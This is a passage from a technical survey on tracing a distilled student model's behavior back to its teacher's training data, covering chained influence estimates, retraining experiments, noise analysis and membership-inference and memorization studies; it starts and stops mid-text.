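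*OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write instructions for a teacher. The model's reward is based on how much each resulting example influences the student, minus a fixed penalty if the example is invalid. The penalty discourages bad output, but it would distort a causal trace because the student never trains on invalid examples.

Both corrections treat the filter as fixed. If the filter is a model that was also trained on *z*, the document can influence the student through the filter, and neither formula accounts for this.

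### One query for the whole generated dataset

The sum over examples looks expensive, since every generated example has an effect from every teacher document. But the student effects do not depend on *z*, so an investigator can combine the examples before searching the teacher's data:

1. Choose a behavior *f* and calculate *H*⁻¹∇*f* once for the student. Use it to score every generated example.
2. Apply the baseline and any correction for the filter. Call the resulting weights *w*ᵢ.
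3. Keeping the weights fixed, form one weighted log-likelihood under the teacher:

$$Q(\varphi)=\sum_i w_i\,\log q_\varphi(y_i\mid x_i)$$

4. Treat *Q* as the behavior in an ordinary influence calculation on the teacher:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)\approx-\nabla_\varphi Q^{\top}\,H_T^{-1}\,g_z$$

A high score means *z* makes the teacher more likely to generate examples that strengthen the behavior, or less likely to generate examples that weaken it.

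For 50,000 algebra solutions and 10 million teacher documents, scoring every pair would take 500 billion comparisons and a separate inverse-Hessian calculation on the teacher for each solution. Combining the solutions into one query reduces this to one inverse-Hessian calculation and 10 million comparisons, and gives the same overall score for each document because the influence formula is linear in the behavior. The combined query still requires a gradient for every teacher document and the gradients of all the solutions under both models. The investigator loses the breakdown by solution, but can calculate it afterwards for the few documents that rank highest.

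The query requires each example to be linked to its exact prompt and teacher version. Chang and Zhu found this kind of link missing from some of their own records. Without the prompt, you can't calculate the right log-probability.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that can do much of this work. The library combines many examples into one query and compares the training data with it without storing every gradient. It can also weight a model's answers by a reward and trace the weighted log-likelihood to training data. The team intended this for rewards from an AI judge, and researchers have used it to find the data behind emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. Using student effects as the rewards would carry out steps 3 and 4. The library drops answers with no reward, so rejected answers would need an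 explicit reward of zero where the filter correction requires it.

Bao and colleagues save computation by narrowing their candidates to documents similar in meaning to the behavior before calculating influence. In distillation, this could discard the teacher's training documents that caused the behavior, since they need not resemble the behavior or the generated data.

### Choosing an estimator for each model

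Any method that scores training examples can provide the student effects. *Montessori-Instruct* (2024) takes one training step on a generated example and measures the change in the student's loss on reference data. This takes little compute but doesn't account for how the example interacts with later training.

Influence estimates can be inaccurate if they ignore the optimizer. Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep running averages of past gradients and use them to scale the step for each parameter. Standard influence functions ignore these averages, and a released model usually comes without them. The data Thrush and colleagues generated had the intended effects when they calculated their rewards with Adam, but not when they used plain gradient descent. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested estimates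 with and without AdamW by leaving examples out of single training steps. For Llama 3.2-1B at a low learning rate, estimates that accounted for AdamW had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the true effects, compared with 0.33 for estimates that assumed plain gradient descent. At a learning rate twelve times higher, the correlations fell to 0.28 and 0.16. Errors also grew with the number of training steps after the example.

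Estimating the curvature adds further error. *What's a Credit Worth?* fine-tuned a music model on the work of 22 artists, then repeated the training, leaving out one artist at a time. Influence scores from EK-FAC, a widely used approximation of the curvature, had an average rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects across artists. For 6 of the 22 artists, the correlation was negative.

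A chained estimate has such errors at both links. In a simple model where the errors are independent and effects average zero, the correlation between estimated and true chained influence is the product of the correlations for the two links. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and compared several methods with 400 retrained models. The correlation was 0.979 for MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, and 0.295 for EK-FAC. If those figures held for both teacher and student, the chain would have these correlations:

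| Method for the student | Method for the teacher | Correlation for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | EK-FAC | 0.09 |
| MAGIC | EK-FAC | 0.29 |
| MAGIC | MAGIC | 0.96 |

If Company B gave the firm in the invented case the teacher's final weights and training data, the middle row is the realistic one. The firm trained the student itself, so it can repeat that run to apply MAGIC, which needs the intermediate states of training. It cannot do the same for the teacher without Company B's training code and the budget to use it. Without them, its ranking of the teacher's individual training documents would be weak evidence, useful mainly for choosing which groups of documents to remove in a retraining test.

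## Testing an estimate by retraining teacher and student

A chained estimate predicts how much the student's behavior would shift if someone retrained the teacher without certain documents and then distilled a new student from it. The design below extends the tests that researchers run on single models.

### The experiment, step by step

1. Choose a behavior *f*, score the teacher's training documents and write down the predicted effect of every planned removal. Removing a set *R* from *n* documents should change *f* by about

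$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z\in R}\mathcal{I}_f(z)$$

2. Choose the subsets. Removing the top-ranked documents, the bottom-ranked ones and several random sets of the same size shows whether the top of the ranking matters. Removing random halves of the data tests the ranking as a whole.
3. Retrain the teacher without each subset, from the same starting weights and for the same number of steps. Retrain it on the full data too, since a change in hardware or software could otherwise look like an effect of the removal.
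4. Have each new teacher answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings.
5. Run the original filter on the new answers.
6. Train several students on each filtered dataset, starting from the original student's base model and using a different seed for each.
7. Measure *f* in every student, average over the seeds and compare the changes with the predictions.

The rerun has to use the same assumptions as the estimate. For example, if the estimate counts a rejected answer as lost training data, the rerun must drop that prompt instead of resampling until an answer passes. The student's base model stays unchanged, even if its pretraining data contains the same documents, because the chained estimate covers only influence that passes through the teacher.

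For a rare behavior, the log-probability of the answer is a better choice of *f* than the number of times the answer appears. Saving every retrained teacher and all its answers, including the rejected ones, can also help researchers find where a prediction went wrong.

### Scoring the whole ranking

The standard measure for random subsets is the linear datamodeling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced for single models. They draw *m* random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and train a model on each. The predicted behavior for a subset *S* is the sum of the scores τ of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between predictions and results, which compares only their rank order:

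$$\text{LDS}=\rho_{\text{Spearman}}\Big(\Big\{\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(z)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{f(\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

For example, if an estimate ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and the retrained models rank them 1, 3, 2, 4, the score is 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1, and an uninformative one scores about 0.

Adapting the score to distillation means taking *S* to be a subset of the teacher's training data, using the chained influence as τ, and measuring *f* in the student. The result for each subset should be averaged over the randomness in the teacher's training, the sampling of the teacher's answers, and the student's training.

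Noise in that average lowers the score even when the estimate is good. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and the Spearman correlation behaves similarly. If the true correlation is ρ and each result is an average over *R* training runs, the expected score is about

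$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. They estimated λ at 3.43 for image classifiers trained from scratch, 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for another fine-tuned language model, BERT. With one run per subset, an estimate with a true correlation of 0.50 would score about 0.24 on the image classifiers and 0.42 on GPT-2. This may be why *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports higher scores for several methods when each subset has more seeds.

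With two models, it matters which step the investigator repeats. Suppose the teacher's training, the sampling and the student's training each add as much variance as the real differences between subsets. A perfect estimate would then get these scores:

| Runs for each subset | Noise variance relative to the signal | Score of a perfect estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 teacher, 1 dataset, 5 students | 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 | 0.56 |
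| 1 teacher, 5 datasets, 1 student for each | 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 | 0.65 |
| 5 teachers, 1 dataset and 1 student for each | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.79 |

All three designs use five students per subset. Giving each student its own generated dataset requires only some extra sampling, so it is usually better than training all five on one dataset. But adding more students doesn't average out the noise from using a single teacher.

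An investigator can also correct the score for noise instead of averaging over many runs. Vary and colleagues train on each subset at least twice, estimate the noise variance from the differences between runs, and subtract it from the score. In their experiments, this reproduced the usual five-seed score with half to a fifth as many training runs. For a chained estimate, each repeat would have to start by retraining the teacher, because retraining only the student would miss the other two sources of noise.

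The number of subsets also limits the test. With 100 subsets, an uninformative estimate would score between −0.2 and 0.2 about 95% of the time. In the simple model of error described earlier, using EK-FAC for both teacher and student gave a correlation of only 0.09. Distinguishing that from zero at two standard errors would take about 500 subsets, even without training noise. Single-model studies often reduce the noise by averaging the score over hundreds or thousands of test examples, but someone tracing one behavior has only one example to score.

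A score can also be high when the predicted effects are the wrong size. If the predicted changes are 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and the measured ones are 10, 20 and 30, the score is a perfect 1. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes this point about rank correlation, and adds that summing individual scores can miss the joint effects of several examples. Plotting measured against predicted changes reveals errors in size, because the slope should be close to 1.

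### How much noise a single removal must overcome

A coin shows why testing individual documents is so hard. Suppose the teacher's training data is 100 flips, 60 of them heads, so it learns a probability of 0.600. The student learns from 50 flips sampled from the teacher. Removing one head changes the teacher's estimate to 59/99, or 0.596, a shift of 0.004. The student's sampling error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{50}}=0.069$$

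which is 17 times as large.

We could compare students of the original and retrained teachers in many independent pairs. The difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 0.098, so the average over *N* pairs has a standard error of 0.098/√*N*. The shift of 0.004 equals two standard errors when *N* is about 2,350. With that many pairs, a test that requires a difference of at least two standard errors would detect the shift only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 4,600 pairs.

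Reusing the same random draws makes the comparison much cheaper. For each of the 50 samples, draw one number between 0 and 1 and use it for both teachers. The original teacher produces heads if the number is below 0.600, and the retrained teacher if it is below 0.596. Each teacher still produces heads with the right probability, but their samples differ only when the number falls between the two thresholds, about once in 250 draws. The variance of the difference becomes

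$$\frac{0.004\times0.996}{50}\approx0.00008$$

instead of 0.0096, and about 20 pairs are enough for two standard errors. Those 20 pairs contain 1,000 draws, of which about four change from heads to tails.

With soft labels, the student receives the probabilities 0.600 and 0.596 directly, so there is no sampling noise and one pair shows the whole shift. In a neural network, the starting weights and the order of the data would still add noise, but using the same seeds on both sides can cancel some of it. Vary and colleagues used the same set of seeds for all subsets in their GPT-2 experiment, so any seed effect that was the same for every subset canceled out of the correlation.

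Shared draws help less with long text. One common way to share them is to add the same random noise to both teachers' logits and pick the highest-scoring token. The teachers usually pick the same token if their probabilities are close, but after the first difference they are continuing different texts. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a 500-token solution stays identical 61% of the time and a 2,000-token solution only 14%. Each prompt should have its own stream of random numbers, so that a change in the length of one answer doesn't alter the draws for every answer after it.

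Removing more data also helps. If we remove ten heads instead of one, the teacher's estimate falls to 50/90, a shift of 0.044. Then about 20 independent pairs are enough, or two pairs with shared draws.

### A retraining test with known origins

Bouadi and colleagues also ran removal tests on the model whose behavior they traced to synthetic tasks. The model classifies rows in tables, and its pretraining data consisted of 5,000 of these tasks. The recorded settings let the team compare three things:

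- the known provenance of a task, such as whether the program gave it a "shortcut", a misleading feature that happens to predict the answer;
- the estimated contribution of the task to a behavior, from an influence function or another method;
- the measured effect of removing tasks and training again.

The main behavior was average ROC-AUC on 22 real datasets. ROC-AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence scores lowered average ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing random sets of the same size lowered it by a mean of 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across four sets. Removing the 5% with the lowest scores raised it by 0.003.

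The difference between top-ranked and random removal is in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weak. The paper reports a spread only for the random removals. If the top-ranked result came from a single run with the same spread, a *t*-test against the four random removals would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.09. The bottom-ranked result is well within the range expected by chance.

Knowing a task's origin was a poor substitute for measuring its effect. When the behavior was performance on data with shortcuts, shortcut tasks were 1.60 times as common in the top 5% by influence score as in the whole corpus, and 1.81 times as common in the top 5% by TracIn, a method that adds up gradient products over several checkpoints. But TracIn was worse at finding the shortcut tasks that mattered most. When the team removed only shortcut tasks, removing the influence function's top choices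 lowered performance by 0.030 more than removing random ones, compared with 0.023 more for TracIn's. In the main test, choosing tasks by the similarity of their internal representations did worse than choosing at random.

The same mistake is possible with a distilled model. Suppose an estimate for the firm's assistant ranks Company B's introductory dialogues highest. The ranking looks convincing because those dialogues mention the company, but only a rerun can show whether removing them changes the student more than removing others would.

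### Cheaper experiments

An investigator can get a large effect with a known source by planting documents in one copy of the teacher's training data and leaving them out of another. The investigator then checks whether the estimate ranks those documents highly. *Imprinting* (2026) uses a related design without estimating influence. It creates two variants of one teacher, one more willing to accept harm and one more inclined to avoid it, and has both answer the same ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions. Students with different base models shifted toward their own teacher's disposition. An investigator who plants data knows its source but still has to measure its effect. Planted documents are also usually more uniform and distinctive than natural ones, so an estimator that finds them may still fail to trace a behavior with thousands of weak causes.

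Removing a whole source, such as a website or an instruction dataset, produces a larger effect than removing a single document. Testing ten sources takes ten removal runs and one reference run. The results can support a claim about a source, but not about any particular document in it. If two sources contain the same material, the investigator should remove them together as well as separately.

Small proxy models reduce the compute each run needs, but their results may not hold for the real student. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) distilled OLMo-2 teachers into students with 1 billion parameters, using the same public data mixture throughout. With one kind of teacher, moderate distillation improved factual recall in students that started from random weights, but reduced it compared with ordinary training in students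 that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. A proxy should therefore match the real student's stage of training as well as its architecture.

Retraining without some of the fine-tuning data usually takes less compute than retraining without some of the pretraining data, because every rerun can start from the same pretrained teacher. Fine-tuning may also be less noisy, as the lower values of λ for GPT-2 and BERT suggest, although those experiments differed from the image experiment in other ways. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 400 subsets with 20 seeds each, or 8,000 runs, and pretraining a large teacher that many times would be infeasible. But removing only fine-tuning data cannot detect a cause in the pretraining data.

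Retrained pipelines can also be used to test whether a single teacher training example is detectable in the student, and partial retraining is one way to delete data.

### An open teacher and student

Most of these experiments need a teacher whose training data is public. One suitable model family is Apertus, from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, pretrained the teacher, Apertus-8B, on 15 trillion tokens. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, distilled it into three Apertus-v1.1 students with about 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters.

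| Link | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher pretraining data | The sources and scripts to rebuild the dataset | |
| Teacher training | Code, final weights and intermediate checkpoints | |
| Distillation text | About 1.7 trillion tokens from Phase 5, the last phase of the teacher's own pretraining data, which can be rebuilt with the same scripts | |
| Soft labels | Code to compute and save them | The saved labels, about 1.5 petabytes, are not among the listed releases |
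| Student training | Code, main settings and final weights | The listed releases include no intermediate checkpoints |

The soft labels are missing, but anyone with enough computing power can recompute them from the public teacher. Panferov and colleagues kept the 256 largest probabilities for each token. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *Apertus v1.1 0.5B Instruct*, distillation introduced no new data sources.

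An investigator can use this family to test the formula for soft labels, but not the one for sampled text, because the teacher wrote none of the distillation text. The student trains on text from the teacher's own training data, with 90% of the loss weight on matching the teacher and 10% on predicting the actual next token. A document can therefore affect the student directly as well as through the teacher. To isolate the effect through the teacher, an investigator should remove the document from the teacher's data, keep it in the student's text and recompute all the soft labels with the retrained teacher.

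Pretraining the teacher took 3.7 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, computing the soft labels took 1.4 × 10²², and pretraining the smallest student took 2 × 10²¹. One full rerun would therefore take about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, 96% of them for the teacher, and a linear datamodeling score would need at least 100 such reruns. Starting from a teacher checkpoint just before Phase 5 and removing documents only from that phase would cut the computing for each rerun to about 15% of that, if computing is proportional to the number of tokens. But any copies of the documents in earlier phases would still affect the teacher.

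The Apertus release also includes a dataset of text planted for research on data poisoning and memorization, which could provide a ready-made test. The investigator would first have to check whether any of this text was in Phase 5, because if so, the students trained on it directly.

The newer Apertus 1.5 would suit experiments on fine-tuning data. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) list all its training datasets as downloadable in *Apertus 1.5* and release a checkpoint after each main stage of post-training. An investigator could, for example, remove some preference data and rerun only the stages after the last unaffected checkpoint. This would require distilling a new student, because the three Apertus-v1.1 students come from the older teacher.

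OLMo-2 is an alternative with larger teachers. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) distills a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters into students with 1, 7 and 13 billion. The models share a pretraining lineage, so a test that removes pretraining documents would again have to separate the effect of removing them from the teacher's data from the effect of removing them from the student's.

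### Finding out which link failed

If the estimate predicts that removing a set of documents will weaken the behavior, but the new students behave as before, the documents might still matter. Copies of them elsewhere in the teacher's data may have the same effect, or the experiment may be too noisy to show the change. A large change that the estimate did not predict shows that the documents matter and that the estimate is wrong.

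The first check is to rerun the whole pipeline several times without removing any data. If the behavior, averaged over as many runs as the test used, still varies by more than the predicted effect, the experiment could not have confirmed the prediction.

If noise isn't the explanation, the investigator can test the retrained teacher on its own. The chained estimate predicts how the removal will change the teacher's log-probability of each original generated example. The investigator can measure those changes without generating new text or training a student, then replace the estimated changes in the formula with the measured ones while keeping the estimated effect of each example on the student.

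Take document *w* from the earlier table of three generated examples, where its estimated total was 0.090. Suppose retraining shows that its effect on the teacher's log-probability of example 2 is really +0.20, not −0.60. The total becomes

$$0.30\times0.05-0.10\times0.20+0.05\times0.30=0.010$$

If the measured effect on the student is also about 0.010, the error was in the estimate for the teacher. If it is still far from 0.010, the error is in a later step.

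Next, the investigator can check the filter by comparing how many answers pass it before and after the removal, then training students on the new teacher's unfiltered answers. If the prediction for unfiltered data holds but the one for filtered data fails, the filter correction is probably wrong, or the filter depends on the removed documents.

Retraining only the student, after removing groups of teacher-generated examples from its dataset, tests the link between those examples and the student's behavior on its own. The estimated effects of the removed examples should predict how the student's behavior changes.

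Once the investigator knows which model's estimate failed, results from Deng and colleagues can help narrow down the cause. They distinguish errors caused by using the wrong optimizer in the formula, errors caused by the first-order approximation, and small differences caused by hardware. On small image classifiers, estimates that accounted for AdamW ranked examples almost perfectly when only a few training steps remained, even at high learning rates. This suggests retraining with the documents left out of only the last few steps. If the estimate fails there too, it probably misrepresents the training procedure. If it works there but fails over the whole run, approximation errors are probably building up. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to predict, without retraining, which examples will have large errors. Its predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors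 on small image classifiers, the only models they checked.

Both links can also pass their separate tests while the full prediction fails, for example when the removal changes the teacher too much for the first-order formula to hold. Removing a tenth of the documents and then gradually more would show where the prediction starts to fail. Bouadi and colleagues' results show why the size of the removal matters. Removing the top 10% of tasks lowered performance by 0.012, no more than removing the top 5% did. If the second 5% had positive scores, adding up the scores would have predicted a larger fall.

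## Whether single teacher training examples can be detected in the student

Removing one document from a teacher's training data usually changes the student's behavior by much less than the noise between training runs. The document may still have an effect that a test designed for it can detect, and researchers look for two kinds of effect.

A model has memorized a passage if it can reproduce it. Borkar and colleagues prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a training passage and generate the most likely next token at each step. They count the passage as memorized only if the next 50 tokens all match the original. Membership inference is a less demanding test, used to infer whether an example was in the training set, often from the probability the model assigns to it. It can succeed on text that the model could never reproduce.

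Neither test identifies the cause of a behavior. The firm in the hypothetical case might prove that a particular dialogue was in Company B's training data without learning whether that dialogue made the firm's assistant answer "Company B".

### Training with and without one example

Jagielski and colleagues showed that distillation does not reliably hide the teacher's data. They trained many teachers, half with a given example and half without it, and recorded the logit that each one gave to the example's correct class. Fitting a normal curve to each half gives a likelihood ratio for any new model:

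$$\Lambda(z)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(s)}{p_{\text{out}}(s)}$$

where *s* is the new model's logit for example *z*. A ratio above 1 favors membership.

They adapted this test to distillation in two ways. The Transfer version fits the curves to teachers and applies them to a student. In the End-to-End version, every teacher also trains a student, and the curves are fitted to those students. This is counterfactual retraining in reverse, since the investigator starts with a student and tries to infer whether its teacher trained on the example. The End-to-End version requires the inputs that the student trained on, while the Transfer version needs only data similar to the teacher's.

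The teacher and student trained on separate data. Distillation lowered the End-to-End test's average accuracy but barely protected some examples. For 5% of the teacher's examples, accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 images, and by less than 5 and 4 points on two other datasets. Examples that were easy to detect in the teacher also tended to be easy to detect in the student.

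To locate the information, the team restricted the test to predictions on images from the student's training set. They could tell with 73% accuracy whether one photograph of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training set, using only predictions on ten other images. Only two of the ten showed birds. The other eight had similar red coloring, and training on the parrot photograph had shifted the teacher's predictions for them slightly toward birds. The same kind of leak appeared in the random-label experiments, which used artificial data.

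The signal was concentrated in a few of the student's images and in the logit for the teacher example's class. The test did no better than chance when the team used all the student's images and the logit for each image's own class. The team had to retrain 4,000 models to find the right images. Even with those images, 73% accuracy is modest evidence about one released student, because it corresponds to odds of only 2.7 to 1.

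When the team restored the near-duplicates it had removed from CIFAR-10, teacher images with a close copy in the student's data became easier to detect. Temperature had a milder effect. Lowering it from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of teacher training examples detected about fourfold, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and hardly changed the student's accuracy.

### Passages that the student can reproduce

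Borkar and colleagues measured memorization in the Pythia teacher, student and baseline that they had trained on a million passages from the FineWeb collection, and repeated the experiment with two other model families. The table gives the percentage of passages that each model memorized:

| | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | 8.90% | 3.45% |
| Baseline of the student's size, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.86% |
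| Student, soft labels | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.26% |

The Pythia teacher memorized 1,955 passages that the baseline did not, and only 18 of them passed to the student. Almost everything else that the student memorized, 676 of 706 passages, was text that the teacher and the baseline had both memorized. These passages were unusually predictable and compressible.

The student trained on the same million passages as the teacher, so this result does not show whether data seen only by the teacher reaches the student. The 18 may include passages that a model of this size nearly memorizes without a teacher's help. A further experiment suggests that the text mattered more than the teacher. The team removed the 706 passages from the distillation text and kept the same teacher, which had memorized 694 of them. The new student memorized only four passages. The paper does not say whether the team tested the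 new student on the removed passages, which would show whether data seen only by the teacher had reached it.

When trained on text the teacher wrote, the student memorized 50 of the teacher-specific passages instead of 18 (the paper rounds this down to 2.7 times as many), though its overall memorization rate was again 0.07%. The experiment's design explains part of the increase. The teacher wrote its text by continuing the first 50 tokens of each training passage, always picking the most likely token, and the memorization test works the same way. The generated data therefore contained a word-for-word copy of the next 50 tokens of every passage the teacher had memorized, about 3,330 in all. The student reproduced 723 of them. A developer who asked the teacher to solve algebra problems would collect far fewer such copies.

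Borkar and colleagues also found that a higher temperature reduced memorization, whereas it made Jagielski and colleagues' membership test more successful. Both results can hold because a higher temperature flattens the targets, which can make the student less certain of the exact next token. To complete a memorized passage, the student must rank the right token first 50 times in a row. If it has a 99% chance of doing so at each position, independently of the others, it completes 61% of passages, but at 97% it completes only 22%. The flatter targets also give more weight to small probabilities, which can carry information about membership.

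### Why translation students memorized more

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, reached a result that seems to contradict this one. They trained large translation models on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, had them translate the source sentences from those pairs, and trained smaller students on the output. They also trained baseline models of the students' size on the original translations.

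The students reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations than the baselines did. The gap was much larger for extractive memorization, the paper's term for producing the full translation from at most three quarters of the source sentence. The share of reproduced translations that were extractively memorized was 57% higher for students than for baselines. From English to German, the baseline had about 12,000 such cases, the student 22,000 and the teacher 36,000. Yet on average the students had received only 18.4% of the original translations, the ones the teacher reproduced exactly.

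The form of distillation cannot be the whole explanation, because Borkar and colleagues' students memorized less than the baseline even when they trained on text written by the teacher. The tasks differ more. A translation is often short and largely determined by its source, so a competent model will match many originals without memorizing them. This may be why the teacher's output contained 18.4% of the original translations, against 0.33% of the web passages. The translation students therefore trained on much more of the original data. Decoding also mattered. In one language pair, the students' extractive memorization fell slightly below the baseline's when the teacher searched over several candidate translations instead of taking the most likely word each time.

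The studies agree better on examples that only a large model can memorize. Dankers and Raunak estimated each example's counterfactual memorization, which is the probability that a model gives to the correct translation when the example is in its training data, minus the probability when it isn't:

$$\text{CM}(x,y)=p_{\text{with}}(y\mid x)-p_{\text{without}}(y\mid x)$$

This score measures how much an example influences the model's ability to produce that example. Examples with high scores for the teacher were no more likely than others to appear in the student's output. Similarly, only 18 of the 1,955 teacher-specific web passages passed to the student. A student can therefore memorize more than a baseline overall without learning the examples that best distinguish its teacher.

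### Membership tests on language models

The most useful experiments for tracing give the teacher data that the student never receives. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, divided 11,000 instruction examples evenly between teacher and student and checked that the halves did not overlap. They compared six distillation methods and seven membership tests. The best test reached an AUC between 0.93 and 0.98 on the teachers, while the reported results on the students ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 depending on the distillation method.

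An AUC of 0.83 describes how well a test ranks many examples, but accusing a developer over one document requires a test that rarely flags documents the teacher never saw. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of such documents, the tests flagged only about 1.8% of the documents in the teacher's data, on average, for students from the OPT model family. If a document had a 50% chance of being in the teacher's data beforehand, a flag at this threshold would raise that chance to 65%.

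The effect of on-policy distillation is harder to predict. Replacing the fixed training text with text generated by the student raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.76 for one student and from 0.76 to 0.83 for another. Minimizing the reverse divergence, as many on-policy methods do, lowered the AUC.

Zhang and colleagues also found that classification and questions about a supplied text had the most word-for-word memorization but some of the weakest membership signals, with AUCs under 0.60. The AUC was close to 0.90 for creative writing and brainstorming. An investigator who used only one of the two measures would draw the wrong conclusion about half of these tasks. In the introduction, they describe their headline figure of 11.35% as the share of the teacher's memorized samples that students also memorize, but in the results section they define it as the share of samples for which both models reproduce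 the same number of tokens.

Some comparisons of teachers and students provide little evidence about whether the teacher's training examples can be detected in the student. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) tested twelve pairs of existing models and found similar overall accuracy on teachers and students. Its non-members came from datasets released after the models, so a test could succeed by recognizing newer text. The paper also counted all the teacher's training data as the student's by definition.

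A test for training examples can give a weak result because it scores the wrong text. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation in which the teacher sees a reference answer hidden from the student. They tried to infer which prompts and reference answers the developer had used. The strongest existing test on each student had an average AUC of 0.614, mostly from scoring the fixed reference answer. The strongest existing test reached 0.826 when applied to new text that the student wrote, and the team's own method reached 0.875. That method compares each token's probability with the highest probability that any of eight students trained without the record gave it. These records belong to the distillation stage, and the student trained on the prompts, so the result doesn't show that the teacher's own training data is equally exposed.

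The text a student was trained on is easier to detect than the data its teacher was trained on. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 student only on reasoning written by a teacher, then tested whether particular solutions were in that data. The AUC was 0.970 when the teacher was DeepSeek-R1 and 0.869 when it was Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Which examples get into the generated text

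When the student trains only on text the teacher writes, a teacher training example can be detected in the student only if it affected that text. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) planted examples in the data used to fine-tune a language model, had the model write new movie reviews or news articles, and ran membership tests on that text without access to the model. The AUC was 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news. A planted example had to occur eight times as often to be as detectable from the text as from the model itself.

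Strange examples were the easiest to detect in the model because it could learn their details only from them. But they had little effect on the ordinary reviews and articles it generated, so they were harder to detect in that text. The planted examples that were easiest to detect there began like normal text and ended unusually. Jagielski and colleagues found that when students were trained on soft labels, the examples most exposed in the teacher tended to stay exposed in the student. This may not hold for students trained on sampled text, so a teacher's most distinctive documents may not be the most likely to have reached the student.

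Generated text can also contain training examples in altered form. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted OLMo 2 with only the markers that open a user's turn, and the model wrote questions and answers resembling its fine-tuning data. One was an arithmetic problem with the same numbers, solution and correct option as a training example, but different wrong options. The pair scored 0.70 on a standard measure of matching characters, below the usual memorization threshold of 0.9, but 0.99 on a measure of similar meaning. The team estimates that character matching misses at least 90% of the extractable data.

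Borkar and colleagues also counted matches that allow small changes in wording, and their student still had fewer than the baseline, 502 against 1,104. Matching by meaning can produce false matches, because school arithmetic problems resemble one another whether or not a model has trained on them. An investigator should also measure how closely the generated text matches similar documents that the teacher never saw, and count only the similarity to the training data that exceeds that level.

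### One image or a whole collection

The contrast between single examples and groups is clearest in image generators. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps, and developers often distill it into a student that needs only one. In *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on a random half of each of three image datasets. Each teacher generated 100,000 images, and the students trained only on those. Three tests for detecting single training images worked on the teachers but performed close to chance on the students.

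Li and colleagues then tested whole sets of images, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2=S_{PP}+S_{QQ}-2S_{PQ}$$

The first two terms are the average similarity between two images from the same set, *P* or *Q*, and the last uses the average similarity between an image from *P* and one from *Q*. The result is near zero if images are as similar across the sets as within them. The test repeatedly draws small samples from the student's output, the suspected training images and reference images that the teacher did not use. It then counts how often the suspected images are closer to the student's output than the reference images are.

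The test was about 100% accurate when all the suspected images came from the teacher's training data, and about 92% accurate when only 30% did. Accuracy fell to 83% with the smallest sets, which had 600 suspected images and 1,200 reference images.

The paper concludes that the students memorized no individual images, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. None of its three single-image tests compared the student with students from pipelines retrained without the tested image. Jagielski and colleagues made that comparison for classifiers. A test that uses more compute might still find a few exposed images.

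Other evidence suggests that distilled image models reproduce training images much less often than their teachers do. Jiang and Zou (2026), in *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, started students from pretrained diffusion models and compared them with teachers that made images of similar quality. With 3,000 training images from CIFAR-10, 21.68% of the teacher's output closely resembled a training image, compared with 2.83% of the student's.

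### How many examples a trace needs

A simple model shows why sets work where single examples fail. Suppose an example's test score rises by *d* standard deviations if the example was in the teacher's data. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the best possible accuracy from one score is Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *d* = 0.1, that is 52%. If *n* examples were either all in the data or all absent, their average score separates the two cases by

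$$D_n=\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

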